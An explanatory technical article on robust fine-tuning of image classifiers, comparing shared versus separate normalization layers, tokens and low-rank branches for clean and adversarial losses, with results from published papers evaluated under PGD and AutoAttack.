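# Separate Lightweight Branches for Clean and Adversarial Objectives in Robust Fine-Tuning

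## Clean and adversarial losses in robust fine-tuning

Robust fine-tuning adapts a pretrained image classifier to a new task and, in the same training run, makes it resistant to small malicious changes in its input. A common recipe trains on every image twice, once unaltered and once altered by an attack, and adds the two losses. This usually lowers accuracy on ordinary images. Since 2019, researchers have tried to reduce that drop by giving one loss, or each loss, its own small set of parameters, such as a second set of normalization layers, a second input token, or a low-rank branch. Clean and adversarial images still share the rest of the network, but not every design trains it with both losses.

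### Attacks

An adversarial example is a slightly altered copy of an image that the classifier gets wrong although it got the original right. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, give the formal condition. Let $s_k(x)$ be the classifier's score for class $k$, and let $x$ be an image that it correctly assigns to class $y$. In the most common setting, an image $x'$ with valid pixel values is adversarial if

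$$\arg\max_k s_k(x') \neq y \quad\text{and}\quad \|x'-x\|_\infty \le \epsilon .$$

The norm in the second condition is the largest change to any single pixel value, and the perturbation budget $\epsilon$ caps it. Pixel values in an ordinary image file run from 0 to 255, so a budget of 8/255 lets the attacker change every value by up to 8. Most experiments use 4/255 or 8/255.

Clean accuracy is the share of unmodified test images that the classifier gets right. Robust accuracy is the share it still gets right under a named attack with a stated budget. The attack is named because it searches for changes to an image that cause an error, and it can miss changes that another attack would find.

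The standard search is projected gradient descent (PGD). Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, write one step of it as

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\left(x^t + \eta\,\mathrm{sgn}\,\nabla_x L(x^t, y)\right).$$

The attacker computes how the loss $L$ changes with each pixel value, moves every value by a fixed step $\eta$ in the direction that raises the loss, and projects ($\Pi$) the result back inside the budget. PGD-10 takes ten such steps, often from a random starting point. The older fast gradient sign method (FGSM) takes a single step of size $\epsilon$.

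Mądry and colleagues restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several test images and found that the final loss values clustered tightly. They conjectured that no attack relying on gradients alone would do much better. That was a reasonable reading of their own networks, but it does not carry over to every network, and the reason is in the loss that PGD climbs. With the usual cross-entropy loss, and with $p_k$ for the probability that the network gives to class $k$, the gradient is

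$$\nabla_x L = -(1-p_y)\,\nabla_x s_y + \sum_{i\neq y} p_i\,\nabla_x s_i .$$

If the network is extremely confident, $p_y$ is almost 1, every other $p_i$ is almost 0, and finite computer arithmetic rounds the whole expression to zero. PGD then has no direction to follow. Multiplying all the scores by a large constant is enough to cause this without changing any of the classifier's decisions, so the network looks robust but is as vulnerable to attack as before. A badly chosen step size can also make PGD fail.

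Croce and Hein responded with AutoAttack, an ensemble of four attacks. Two are versions of PGD that adjust their step size automatically, and one of these uses a loss that is unaffected by rescaling the scores. The third looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the predicted class, and the fourth, Square Attack, uses random search and needs no gradients. An image counts as robust only if all four attacks fail on it. Of 49 published models, all but one had lower robust accuracy under AutoAttack than their original papers had reported, and for 13 the drop exceeded ten percentage points. In the most extreme case, a classifier for CIFAR-10 (a standard set of small images in ten classes) kept 89.48% accuracy under the improved PGD with cross-entropy but 0.00% under the full ensemble.

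Most gaps are much smaller than that, but a gap of around three points between PGD and AutoAttack is common even for sound defenses. Many of the gains of one fine-tuning design over another are no bigger, so a gain measured with PGD-10 alone is weak evidence.

### Adding the two losses

Adversarial training puts the attack inside the training loop. At each step PGD looks for a perturbation that raises the loss, and the optimizer then updates the weights to lower the loss on the perturbed image. Mixing this with ordinary training gives the combined loss, which Rebuffi, Croce and Gowal (2022), in *Revisiting Adapters with Adversarial Training*, write as

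$$\alpha\, L(f(x), y) \;+\; (1-\alpha)\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\epsilon} L(f(x+\delta), y).$$

Here $f$ is the network and $\delta$ the perturbation. Setting $\alpha = 1$ gives standard training, and $\alpha = 0$ gives the adversarial training of Mądry and colleagues.

The main alternative is TRADES, from Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*. It starts from an identity: the error rate under attack equals the error rate on clean images plus the share of images that the classifier gets right but that lie within $\epsilon$ of its decision boundary. The first part calls for an ordinary loss on clean images, the second for something that pushes the boundary away from the data. Zhang and colleagues state the second term for a general loss. In fine-tuning work it usually appears as a KL divergence, a measure of how far one probability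 distribution is from another, as in Xu, Zhang and Kankanhalli (2023), in *AutoLoRa*:

$$L_{\mathrm{CE}}(f(x), y) \;+\; \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\left(f(x'), f(x)\right).$$

The label $y$ is missing from the second term. If the network gives the same wrong answer before and after the attack, with the same probabilities, the KL term is zero. It penalizes a changed prediction and leaves correctness to the first term. (The combined loss above uses the label in both places.)

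The weight $\beta$ controls the trade-off between clean and robust accuracy. Zhang and colleagues trained a ResNet-18, a small convolutional network, on CIFAR-10 with a budget of 0.031, just under 8/255. Increasing $\beta$ from 0.1 to 5 raised robust accuracy under 20-step PGD from 26.53% to 50.64% and lowered clean accuracy from 91.31% to 81.72%.

### Why robustness costs clean accuracy

Newer networks still lose clean accuracy when trained for robustness. Wang, Ding and Wang (2026), in *Sparse Fine-Tuning for Parameter-Efficient Adversarial Training*, start with a vision transformer (a network that processes an image as a sequence of patches) that has 96.26% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 and no robustness. Adversarial fine-tuning of all its weights at 8/255 raised its accuracy under AutoAttack to 41.16% but lowered its clean accuracy to 85.04%.

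The best-known explanation comes from Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*. In their toy problem, one feature agrees with the label 95% of the time and is too large for the attacker to flip, while many other features are each weakly correlated with the label. Averaging the weak features gives almost perfect clean accuracy, but a small perturbation can reverse all of their correlations with the label at once. They prove that any classifier with 99% clean accuracy on this problem has at most 19% robust accuracy. Mądry and colleagues instead point to capacity. They argue that a boundary that stays some distance from every image is more complicated than one that only separates the classes, so a network needs to be larger to represent it.

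*A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (2020) argues that the trade-off is "not intrinsic" to image classification. Near-identical images from different classes are so rare that none appear in the test sets, so current training methods are the more likely cause.

The benefit of separate parameters depends on which explanation of the drop in clean accuracy is correct. If the training method is the cause, a better arrangement of the two losses might recover the lost accuracy within a single classifier. If Tsipras and colleagues' toy problem represents photographs well, no single classifier can have both high clean accuracy and robustness, and extra parameters can at most provide two classifiers in one network, with a clean mode and a robust mode.

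### Fine-tuning and its starting point

A pretrained classifier consists of a feature extractor, which turns an image into a list of numbers, and a head, the final linear layer, which turns those numbers into class scores. Fine-tuning for a new task replaces the head with a randomly initialized one and continues training on the new images. Robust fine-tuning includes adversarial examples in the training loss.

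This adds an attack to every training step. *Are Fast Methods Stable in Adversarially Robust Transfer Learning?* (2025) reports that it can take up to ten times the compute of standard fine-tuning. The paper also found that replacing PGD with the one-step FGSM during fine-tuning cut training time by a factor of four and lost on average only 0.39% robustness at $\epsilon = 4$ and 1.39% at $\epsilon = 8$.

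The choice of starting point matters more. Most public models are pretrained on clean images, but a few are pretrained adversarially, which builds robustness into the feature extractor before fine-tuning begins. *Initialization Matters for Adversarial Transfer Learning* (Hua, Gu and colleagues, 2023) compared six fine-tuning methods from both starting points, using PGD-7 in training and PGD-10 in testing, both at 8/255. With standard pretraining, none of the methods that train only a small part of the network reached 20% robust accuracy on Caltech256, a set of everyday object photographs, and training only the head stayed below 5%. Starting from CLIP, which was pretrained on far more data but without attacks, did not help.

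More recent work softens that conclusion, at least when all the weights are trainable. In *Robust Fine-Tuning from Non-Robust Pretrained Models*, Ngnawé, Heuillet and colleagues (2025) traced much of the damage to the first epochs. With a fixed perturbation budget of 4/255, a network could take ten epochs on an easy dataset, or more than thirty on a hard one, before its accuracy on the new task rose above 5%. They instead started with a budget of zero and raised it linearly to the target later in training. For a vision transformer on a dataset of aircraft types, this raised clean accuracy from 6.40% to 58.60% and accuracy under attack from 2.80% to 13.20%. The schedule helps the network adapt to the new task, but accuracy under attack is still poor, and starting from a standard model still works less well than starting from a robust one.

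Xu and colleagues tested separate branches by fine-tuning adversarially pretrained networks, whereas Rebuffi and colleagues trained theirs from scratch. The two sets of results are therefore not directly comparable, and a design's success may depend partly on the starting point.

### The small parts

A normalization layer does two things to the values $u$ that pass through one channel of a network. It standardizes them, and then it applies a learned scale $\gamma$ and a learned offset $b$:

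$$u \;\mapsto\; \gamma\,\frac{u-\mu}{\sigma} + b .$$

In batch normalization, $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation over all the images in the current training batch. The layer also keeps running averages of both for use at test time, so that the prediction for one image does not depend on the other images in the batch. Layer normalization computes $\mu$ and $\sigma$ from each image separately and has no batch statistics to store. A batch normalization layer with 512 channels holds 1,024 learned parameters and 1,024 stored statistics, so duplicating it adds very little to the model's size. But the copy has both its own statistics and its own learned parameters, so duplicating the whole layer does not reveal which of the two mattered.

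A low-rank update changes a weight matrix $W$ by adding a product of two thin matrices:

$$W' = W + BA .$$

If $W$ is 512 by 512, it has 262,144 weights. With rank 8, $B$ is 512 by 8 and $A$ is 8 by 512, so together they have 4,096 + 4,096 = 8,192 weights, about 3% of the original number. However, $BA$ can change the layer's output along at most eight directions. In the usual form of the method, LoRA (low-rank adaptation), $W$ stays frozen and training updates only $A$, $B$ and the head.

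Whether LoRA fine-tuning can produce a robust model seems to depend on how the model was pretrained. Starting from an adversarially pretrained vision transformer, Hua and colleagues got 50.72% accuracy under PGD-10 with LoRA and 44.15% with full fine-tuning, averaged over CIFAR-10 and Caltech256. Wang and colleagues started from standard pretraining and found the opposite order on TinyImageNet, a harder dataset with 200 classes, where rank-32 LoRA reached 4.89% under AutoAttack and full fine-tuning reached 14.92%. The two experiments also differ in other ways, so the comparison is loose, but it fits the idea that a low-rank update can preserve robustness more easily than it can create it. That gives some reason to train the small branch on the clean loss and the full weights on the adversarial loss.

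### Telling the designs apart

Nearly every design with separate branches combines these same elements, and the names do little to distinguish them. For example, two methods described as using "dual batch normalization" can do quite different things. It is easier to tell the designs apart by asking three questions.

1. Which parameters does the design duplicate? Rebuffi and colleagues get by with a second copy of one input token, 768 extra numbers in a network of 86 million. Xu and colleagues add a low-rank branch, which at ranks up to 8 stays under 5% of the feature extractor.
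2. Which loss updates each copy, and which updates the shared weights? With the two tokens, each loss trains its own token and both train everything else. In AutoLoRa the clean loss trains the branch and only the adversarial loss reaches the feature extractor, an arrangement meant to keep conflicting gradients out of the same weights.
3. Which copy does the network keep at inference? Rebuffi and colleagues keep both tokens, so the user can switch between them. Xu and colleagues discard the branch after training and run an ordinary classifier, with no switch and no extra cost.

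## Separate normalization layers for clean and adversarial images

The earliest of these designs, from 2019, replaces each batch normalization layer with two, one for clean images and one for adversarial images. Both kinds of image share every other layer. The original experiments used networks trained from scratch on ImageNet, a collection of over a million photographs in 1,000 classes. They did not test robust fine-tuning, and a pretrained network may well behave differently.

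### One training step

Here $\theta$ denotes the shared weights, mostly convolutions, and $\phi_c$ and $\phi_a$ denote the scales and offsets of the clean and adversarial normalization layers, respectively. One training step goes as follows.

1. The training program draws a batch of clean images $x$ with labels $y$.
2. PGD makes an adversarial copy $x'$ of each image. PGD needs gradients from the network, so the designer has to choose which normalization layers to use during the attack. Xie, Tan and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Improve Image Recognition*, use the adversarial ones.
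3. The clean images pass through the shared convolutions and the clean normalization layers. Each of these layers computes its mean and standard deviation from the clean images alone and updates its own running averages.
4. The adversarial images pass through the same convolutions and the adversarial normalization layers, which keep their own statistics in the same way.
5. The program adds the two losses, and the optimizer updates all the parameters together.

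The sum in the last step is

$$L_c + L_a = L(\theta,\phi_c;\,x,y) + L(\theta,\phi_a;\,x',y),$$

and its gradients are

$$\nabla_\theta = \nabla_\theta L_c + \nabla_\theta L_a, \qquad \nabla_{\phi_c} = \nabla_{\phi_c} L_c, \qquad \nabla_{\phi_a} = \nabla_{\phi_a} L_a .$$

The clean and adversarial losses each update a separate set of normalization layers, but both update all the other parameters, which make up nearly the whole network. In the largest model in Xie and colleagues' main experiments, the second set of normalization layers adds 0.5% to the parameter count. If the two losses pull a convolution's weights in opposite directions, duplicating the normalization layers does not remove that conflict.

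Using a second set of normalization layers, with clean and adversarial images in separate batches, removes one link between the two losses. When a mixed batch passes through a single normalization layer, the mean and standard deviation depend on every image, so the loss on a clean image also depends on the adversarial images in its batch, and its gradient flows back through them.

### Clean images and robustness on ImageNet

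In *Intriguing properties of adversarial training at scale*, Xie and Yuille (2019) studied which parts of the adversarial training recipe matter on a large dataset. They trained ResNet-152, a convolutional network with 152 layers, for 110 epochs with a perturbation budget of 16/255, twice the largest budget in most later work. They ran PGD for 30 steps in training and up to 2,000 in testing.

Their attack was targeted. For each image, the attacker picks one of the 1,000 classes at random and tries to push the prediction towards it. This is harder than causing any mistake at all, such as confusing two breeds of dog, so the robust accuracies below are probably higher than they would be under an untargeted attack with the same budget. They are useful for comparing rows with each other, but not with results from other papers.

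| Training images | Normalization | Clean accuracy | PGD-10 | PGD-2000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean only | One set | 78.9% | not reported | not reported |
| Adversarial only | One set | 62.3% | 52.5% | 39.2% |
| Both | One set | 78.0% | 56.2% | 20.9% |
| Both | Two sets, tested with the adversarial layers | 64.4% | 51.8% | 38.3% |
| Both | Two sets, tested with the clean layers | 79.3% | not reported | not reported |
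| Both | Group normalization, one set | 67.5% | 52.1% | 39.0% |

When Xie and Yuille added clean images to adversarial training with one set of normalization layers, robust accuracy fell from 39.2% to 20.9%. With separate sets for clean and adversarial images, it was 38.3%, provided that the network used its adversarial layers at test time. With its clean layers, the same network classified clean images slightly better than a network trained only on clean images. The result was in effect two familiar classifiers with shared convolutions, and neither combined high clean accuracy with robustness. With the adversarial layers, clean accuracy was 64.4%, only about two points above that of a network trained on adversarial images alone.

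The harm from mixing appears only under a long attack. Under PGD-10, the network with one set of layers looked like the most robust in the table. Its accuracy kept falling with more steps, while the accuracy of the two-set network in robust mode barely changed between 500 and 2,000 steps. The gap was wider when Xie and Yuille trained with five PGD steps instead of 30: the one-set network ended with 0.0% accuracy under PGD-2000 and the two-set network with 31.2%. AutoAttack did not exist yet, so nobody tested these networks with a gradient-free attack.

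Xie and Yuille also varied the number of clean images while keeping all the adversarial ones. They describe removing clean images as a way to gain robustness, which is true at the extremes. In between, the trend is inconsistent. Removing 40% of the clean images lowered robust accuracy from 20.9% to 15.3%, and removing 60% raised it to 29.1%. Small differences between these networks therefore deserve little weight, but the 17-point gap between one set of normalization layers and two is much too large to dismiss.

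### The mixed-distribution argument

Xie and Yuille propose that clean and adversarial images come from two different distributions. They argue that the batch statistics used by a normalization layer are hard to estimate when a batch mixes the two.

A little arithmetic makes the argument more concrete. If half of the values in a channel have mean $\mu_c$ and standard deviation $\sigma_c$, and the other half have $\mu_a$ and $\sigma_a$, the mixed batch has

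$$\mu = \frac{\mu_c+\mu_a}{2}, \qquad \sigma^2 = \frac{\sigma_c^2+\sigma_a^2}{2} + \frac{(\mu_c-\mu_a)^2}{4}.$$

Suppose the clean values have mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the adversarial values have mean 1 and standard deviation 2. The layer then subtracts 0.5 and divides by 1.66. The clean values come out with mean −0.30 and standard deviation 0.60, and the adversarial values with mean 0.30 and standard deviation 1.21, so the layer has standardized neither group. The mixture's mean and standard deviation are as easy to compute as any others. The problem, if there is one, is that they suit neither kind of image.

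As evidence, Xie and Yuille plotted the running averages of 20 randomly chosen channels in the two-set network. The clean and adversarial layers stored clearly different values, and those for adversarial images tended to be larger. The plot doesn't show that this difference made the one-set network less robust.

The last row of the table is better evidence. Group normalization divides the channels of each image into groups and standardizes each group using that image alone, so there are no batch statistics to mix. Clean and adversarial images share one scale and one offset per channel. Trained on both kinds of image, this network reached 39.0% under PGD-2000, which is as good as the two-set network in robust mode, and its clean accuracy was three points higher. This fits the argument well, although changing the type of normalization throughout a network may have other effects too. (Later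 experiments contradicted the argument, at least in this form.)

However, Xie and Yuille found that at a budget of 8/255, networks with a single set of layers stayed robust even with clean images in the mix, and they cite other work that found the same on small datasets such as CIFAR-10. They suggest that a smaller budget or simpler images bring the two distributions closer together. Most later papers use CIFAR-10 at 8/255 or less, so any benefit they get from separate layers probably does not come from preventing the collapse that made those layers look necessary on ImageNet.

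In another experiment, closer to fine-tuning, Xie and Yuille took the network trained only on adversarial images and retrained just its normalization layers on clean images for a few epochs. Clean accuracy rose from 62.3% to 73%. When they instead started with a network trained on clean images and retrained its normalization layers on adversarial ones, accuracy under PGD-2000 was 0%. A standard pretrained model also has convolutions trained on clean images, so adding a second set of normalization layers is unlikely to make it robust unless the shared weights also learn from adversarial images.

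### AdvProp: the same structure for clean accuracy

Xie and colleagues used the two sets of layers for the opposite purpose, to try to improve accuracy on ordinary photographs. Their method, AdvProp, treats adversarial examples as extra training data and follows the five steps above. After training, they discard the adversarial layers, so the final network has its usual size and a single mode.

The attacks are milder than Xie and Yuille's. The budgets are 1/255, 2/255, 3/255 and 4/255, for which PGD takes one, three, four and five steps respectively, moving each pixel value by 1/255 per step. The networks are EfficientNets, a family of convolutional networks in sizes from B0 to B7. For each size, the table gives the best ImageNet accuracy among the four budgets.

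| Network | Standard training | AdvProp | Gain (points) | Best budget (out of 255) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B0 | 77.3% | 77.6% | 0.3 | 1 |
| B1 | 79.2% | 79.6% | 0.4 | 1 |
| B2 | 80.3% | 80.5% | 0.2 | 1 |
| B3 | 81.7% | 81.9% | 0.2 | 2 or 3 |
| B4 | 83.0% | 83.3% | 0.3 | 3 or 4 |
| B5 | 83.7% | 84.3% | 0.6 | any |
| B6 | 84.2% | 84.8% | 0.6 | 4 |
| B7 | 84.5% | 85.2% | 0.7 | 4 |

Large networks gain more and tolerate stronger attacks. B0 reached only 77.1% at a budget of 4/255, slightly less than when trained without adversarial images. Xie and colleagues chose the best budget on the same validation images they used to report accuracy. This slightly inflates the results, and the inflation makes up most of the gain for the small networks.

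The gains were larger on harder images. B7's accuracy rose from 37.7% to 44.7% on ImageNet-A, a set of unmodified photographs that classifiers often mislabel, and from 21.8% to 26.6% on images with altered textures. These results show better robustness to difficult images, but they don't show robustness to an attacker.

The second set of layers added little to B7's accuracy, at least on ordinary ImageNet images. Standard training gave 84.5%, training on both kinds of image with a single set of layers gave 85.1%, and AdvProp gave 85.2%, so nearly all of the gain came from the adversarial images themselves. The second set added 0.9 points for B0 and more for ResNets, an older family. On ResNet-152, training on both kinds of image with a single set of layers lowered accuracy by 2.0 points compared with standard training, while AdvProp raised it by 0.8.

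Xie and colleagues think this suggests that larger networks depend less on separate layers to handle two distributions at once. To check, they tested the trained networks on clean images using the adversarial layers instead of the clean ones. Accuracy fell by 3.4 points for B0 but only 1.9 for B7. The corresponding drop in Xie and Yuille's network was about 15 points. The networks differ, but Xie and Yuille also used a larger perturbation budget, 16/255 rather than 4/255, and under the mixed-distribution argument a stronger attack should widen the gap.

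They also tried training on adversarial images for 175 epochs and then fine-tuning on clean ones. B7 reached 84.8%, better than standard training but worse than AdvProp. B3 ended 0.2 points below standard training. They guess that the clean fine-tuning partly overwrites what the network learned from adversarial images, which would be one reason to train on both throughout.

### Medical images

Han, Nebelung and colleagues (2020) tested separate normalization layers on medical images in *Advancing diagnostic performance and clinical usability of neural networks via adversarial training*. They trained ResNet-50 on 191,027 chest X-rays, 3,081 slices from knee MRI scans and 6,691 patches from lung CT scans. For each dataset, they compared standard training, adversarial training with one set of normalization layers, and training on clean and adversarial images with a separate set for each. They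 generated the adversarial training images using ten-step PGD with a budget of 0.005 on a pixel scale from 0 to 1, or about 1.3/255.

They report the area under the ROC curve (AUC), the probability that the network gives a higher score to a randomly chosen image with the condition than to one without it. Chance is 0.5 and perfect ranking is 1. On the lung CT patches, the two-set network scored 0.955 and the standard one 0.952. On the three knee diagnoses, the two networks' AUCs never differed by more than 0.003. Adversarial training with one set of normalization layers clearly lowered the AUC on both of these small datasets.

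Results on the chest X-rays were more mixed. The two-set network did better than the standard one on cardiomegaly, an enlarged heart (0.853 against 0.798), but worse on pneumonia (0.794 against 0.857) and pneumothorax, a collapsed lung (0.791 against 0.865). Han and colleagues found no significant difference for any condition, but their conclusion that the models are equally accurate is too strong. The test set had only 202 images and they required a p-value below 0.001 for significance, so they could easily have missed a real loss. The statistics are also puzzling, because the 95% confidence intervals for pneumonia do not overlap, yet the p-value is 0.350.

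The published version, by Han, Nebelung and colleagues (2021), adds a test of training set size. For cardiomegaly, edema and pneumothorax, the one-set network did about as well with 10% of the X-rays as with all of them, whereas the two-set network kept improving as more were added. On 22,433 X-rays from another institution, the two-set network beat the one-set network and came close to the standard one, though it was slightly worse on cardiomegaly, edema and atelectasis (a partial collapse of the lung).

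These results do not show that one network was both accurate and robust. Han and colleagues do not say which normalization layers they used for the AUC scores. They credit the clean layers with preserving accuracy, so the scores probably come from those. Their attack curves are for the network with ordinary adversarial training. They call the attack iterative FGSM in the 2020 version and PGD in the 2021 version. They give no accuracy under attack for the network with two sets of layers. Their evidence for its robustness is plots in which its loss appears to change smoothly with the input when it uses the adversarial layers.

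Some of the same researchers later made the missing measurements in *Adversarial attacks and adversarial robustness in computational pathology* (Ghaffari Laleh, Truhn and colleagues, 2022), which classified kidney cancers from tissue slides. Because they started from a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet, their experiment is closer to robust fine-tuning than anything else in this early work. On clean slides, the AUC was 0.960 with standard training, 0.954 with adversarial training and 0.946 with dual batch normalization. Under the strongest of their three main PGD attacks, the AUC fell to 0.429 with standard training but only to 0.932 with adversarial training. Dual batch normalization also protected the network, but no better than ordinary adversarial training.

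The budgets were at most 0.0015, which is less than half of one brightness level in an ordinary image file if the pixel values also run from 0 to 1. Given Xie and Yuille's exception for small budgets, there may have been no problem for separate layers to fix.

### Uses in 2025 and 2026

Two recent papers keep the duplicated normalization layers and change what surrounds them. *SOLAR* (Tareen, Fan and colleagues, 2025) uses networks whose width a user can reduce after training by switching off part of every layer. It builds on OATS, an existing method that gives each width its own pair of clean and adversarial normalization layers and lets the user set the balance between accuracy and robustness. SOLAR adds a separate head for each width.

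With training and testing both at 8/255, this raised clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 by up to 4.71 points and robust accuracy by up to 7.71 points over OATS. On CIFAR-100, the largest gains were 1.76 and 1.26 points, respectively. These are the best results among several widths, and the only attack was PGD-7. More importantly, the new heads separate wide networks from narrow ones, while clean and adversarial images still share a head at each width, so the gains are not evidence for separating the two losses any further.

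*UNIFY* (Tareen and Yuan, 2026) uses no adversarial images. It trains one network on five datasets, from handwritten digits to photographs in 200 classes, with separate normalization layers and a separate head for each dataset. A single ResNet-34 of 86.71 MB replaced five separate networks totalling 428.30 MB and slightly exceeded their average accuracy. Shared convolutions can evidently handle datasets that differ far more visibly than a photograph and its adversarial copy. But UNIFY needs a label identifying each image's dataset, and an attacked image comes with no equivalent label marking it as adversarial.

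## Which of the separate parameters matter

A second batch normalization layer has its own batch statistics and its own learned scale and offset. Xie and Yuille attributed the benefit to the separate statistics, but they always duplicated both parts. In later experiments that duplicated one part at a time, the scale and offset mattered more. In a vision transformer, a single extra token can replace them.

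Some algebra helps here. After training, the layer uses its stored statistics, so it applies a straight line to each value $u$ in a channel:

$$\gamma\,\frac{u-\mu}{\sigma}+b \;=\; \frac{\gamma}{\sigma}\,u+\left(b-\frac{\gamma\mu}{\sigma}\right).$$

Changing either the statistics or the scale and offset changes the slope and the intercept, so duplicating either gives the network two different functions. The optimizer adjusts $\gamma$ and $b$ to lower the loss, but it doesn't directly train $\mu$ and $\sigma$, which depend on the images and the earlier layers. If only the statistics are separate, each layer can treat clean and adversarial images differently only to the extent that those statistics differ.

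### Separating one part at a time

Rebuffi and colleagues trained ResNet-50 on ImageNet with the combined loss at a budget of 4/255. Robust accuracy was almost zero by the end of training with one shared set of batch normalization layers, but above 34% with full duplication. They then let clean and adversarial images share their statistics and gave each kind its own scale and offset. Clean and robust accuracy were both about the same as with full duplication.

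In that comparison, the network with shared statistics always normalized adversarial images with the stored running averages, while an ordinary layer uses the statistics of the current batch during training. This difference alone can affect accuracy. Xie and Yuille found that switching to the stored averages for the last ten epochs raised accuracy under PGD-2000 by 3.0 points for a network trained only on adversarial images, and by 1.6 points for their two-set network in robust mode. An effect of that size could make the design look slightly better than it is, but it could not explain a rise from almost zero to 34%.

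In *Towards Understanding Dual BN In Hybrid Adversarial Training* (2024), Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (not the group behind TRADES) added the missing case of separate statistics with a shared scale and offset. They trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 for 110 epochs, with PGD-10 as the training attack and equal weight on the two losses.

| Batch statistics | Scale and offset | Mode | Clean accuracy, 8/255 | AutoAttack, 8/255 | Clean accuracy, 16/255 | AutoAttack, 16/255 |
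|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared | Shared | Only one | 88.06% | 7.03% | 93.70% | 0.48% |
| Separate | Separate | Robust | 82.77% | 46.19% | 61.84% | 23.14% |
| Separate | Separate | Clean | 94.91% | 0.10% | 94.18% | 0.00% |
| Shared | Separate | Robust | 81.86% | 44.63% | 60.02% | 23.43% |
| Shared | Separate | Clean | 94.74% | 0.04% | 94.30% | 0.00% |
| Separate | Shared | Robust | 85.49% | 42.96% | 55.91% | 10.64% |
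| Separate | Shared | Clean | 89.22% | 42.95% | 86.35% | 0.00% |

The paper reports 23.14% for full duplication at 16/255 under AutoAttack in two tables and 22.51% in five others. It does not explain the difference or report the spread over repeated runs, so gaps of less than a point between rows mean little.

A separate scale and offset with shared statistics does about as well as full duplication at both budgets. Separate statistics alone give most of the improvement from full duplication at 8/255, raising accuracy under AutoAttack from 7.03% to about 43%. At 16/255 they reach only 10.64%, less than half the accuracy of full duplication. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to training being harder at the larger budget, which is true but doesn't explain why only this design is affected so much.

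The results at the two budgets fit poorly with the mixed-distribution argument. Xie and Yuille supposed that a smaller budget brings clean and adversarial images closer together, so separate statistics should help most at a large budget. In these networks, separate statistics add 36 points at 8/255 but only 10 points at 16/255.

The paper doesn't discuss another surprising result in the last two rows. With separate statistics only, the two modes of the 8/255 network hardly differ. Its clean mode has 89.22% clean accuracy and still keeps 42.95% under AutoAttack, so the same classifier is fairly good at both. With a separate scale and offset, the network splits into two specialists, and the clean one has no robustness. We would expect this from the algebra if clean and adversarial statistics are close together. But nobody seems to have explained why the small difference made by separate statistics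 is enough to lift the network from 7%.

These findings depend on testing with AutoAttack. Under PGD-10 at 8/255, the fully shared network has 49.75% robust accuracy and the fully duplicated one has 51.33%, a gap too small for most people to investigate. At 16/255, the shared network's robust accuracy falls from 29.86% under PGD-10 to 0.48% under AutoAttack. It has evidently learned to make PGD-10 fail without learning to resist attacks in general.

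*Efficient and Effective Augmentation Strategy for Adversarial Training* (2022) reports a similar result with a different division of the data. Its method, DAJAT, keeps one set of normalization layers for images with simple augmentations (random changes to the training images) and another for images with complex ones. Clean and adversarial images do not get separate layers. Using a single set for both kinds of augmentation made results much worse, but separating only the running statistics worked, and so did separating only the scale and offset. The paper's explanation is that the network needs a different function for each kind of input, and either the statistics or the scale and offset can provide it.

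### Networks without batch statistics

If the mixed-distribution argument is right, networks with layer or group normalization should train well on both the clean and adversarial losses without duplicating any parameters. Xie and Yuille reported this for group normalization.

Rebuffi and colleagues found the opposite. With shared layer or group normalization, their ResNet-50's robust accuracy was unstable during training and almost zero at the end. When they gave clean and adversarial images separate scales and offsets, both versions matched dual batch normalization. They attribute the disagreement to Xie and Yuille's weaker, targeted attack, which missed weaknesses that their own untargeted attack could expose. More steps would not have helped the targeted attack much, since going from 500 to 2,000 steps lowered accuracy only from 39.5% to 39.0%.

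That explanation is reasonable, but a difference in the training attacks could also explain the results. Xie and Yuille trained with 30 steps of PGD, while Rebuffi and colleagues used two. Xie and Yuille's one-set network with batch normalization lost all its robustness when they cut the training attack to five steps. An untargeted attack on the original group-normalized network would settle the question, but neither paper reports one.

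Results from Zhang and colleagues fall in between. They trained on CIFAR-10 at 16/255 with four types of normalization and evaluated with AutoAttack, which is untargeted. Instance normalization, in the fourth row, standardizes each channel of each image separately.

| Network | Normalization | One set: clean accuracy | One set: AutoAttack | Two sets, robust mode: clean accuracy | Two sets, robust mode: AutoAttack |
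|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet | Batch | 93.70% | 0.48% | 61.84% | 22.51% |
| ResNet | Layer | 75.12% | 11.80% | 62.56% | 16.90% |
| ResNet | Group | 81.85% | 14.50% | 70.27% | 18.30% |
| ResNet | Instance | 92.55% | 1.20% | 52.29% | 16.10% |
| Vision transformer | Layer | 92.21% | 1.84% | 58.02% | 12.44% |

(The paper's labels for the two modes of the transformer look swapped, because the mode it labels adversarial has 91.60% clean accuracy and no robustness. The table here assumes that they are.)

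A second scale and offset helped in every case, but the ResNets with layer and group normalization gained only four or five points and kept much of their robustness with a single set. An untargeted attack therefore does not always reduce a group-normalized network's accuracy to zero. The instance-normalized ResNet and the transformer are stronger evidence against the mixed-distribution argument. They have no batch statistics to mix, yet with one set of parameters their robustness collapsed almost as completely as that of the batch-normalized network.

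Clean accuracy is a better predictor of which networks collapsed than the type of statistics. The three single-set networks with more than 92% clean accuracy have almost no robustness, while the two that kept some robustness have clean accuracies of 75% and 82%. A network with no separate parameters seems to end up fitting one loss at the expense of the other, though with only five networks this pattern could be a coincidence.

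A more drastic way to avoid mixed statistics is to remove normalization altogether. *Removing Batch Normalization Boosts Adversarial Training* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) does this with NoFrost, which uses a ResNet that standardizes its weights instead of its activations. It trains on both losses with no separate parameters. On ImageNet at 8/255, NoFrost had 74.06% clean accuracy and 23.56% under a 20-step PGD attack, against 59.28% and 13.57% for adversarial training with batch normalization. It beat dual batch normalization by 0.42 points on clean accuracy and by 11.96 points under one of the two improved PGD attacks in AutoAttack.

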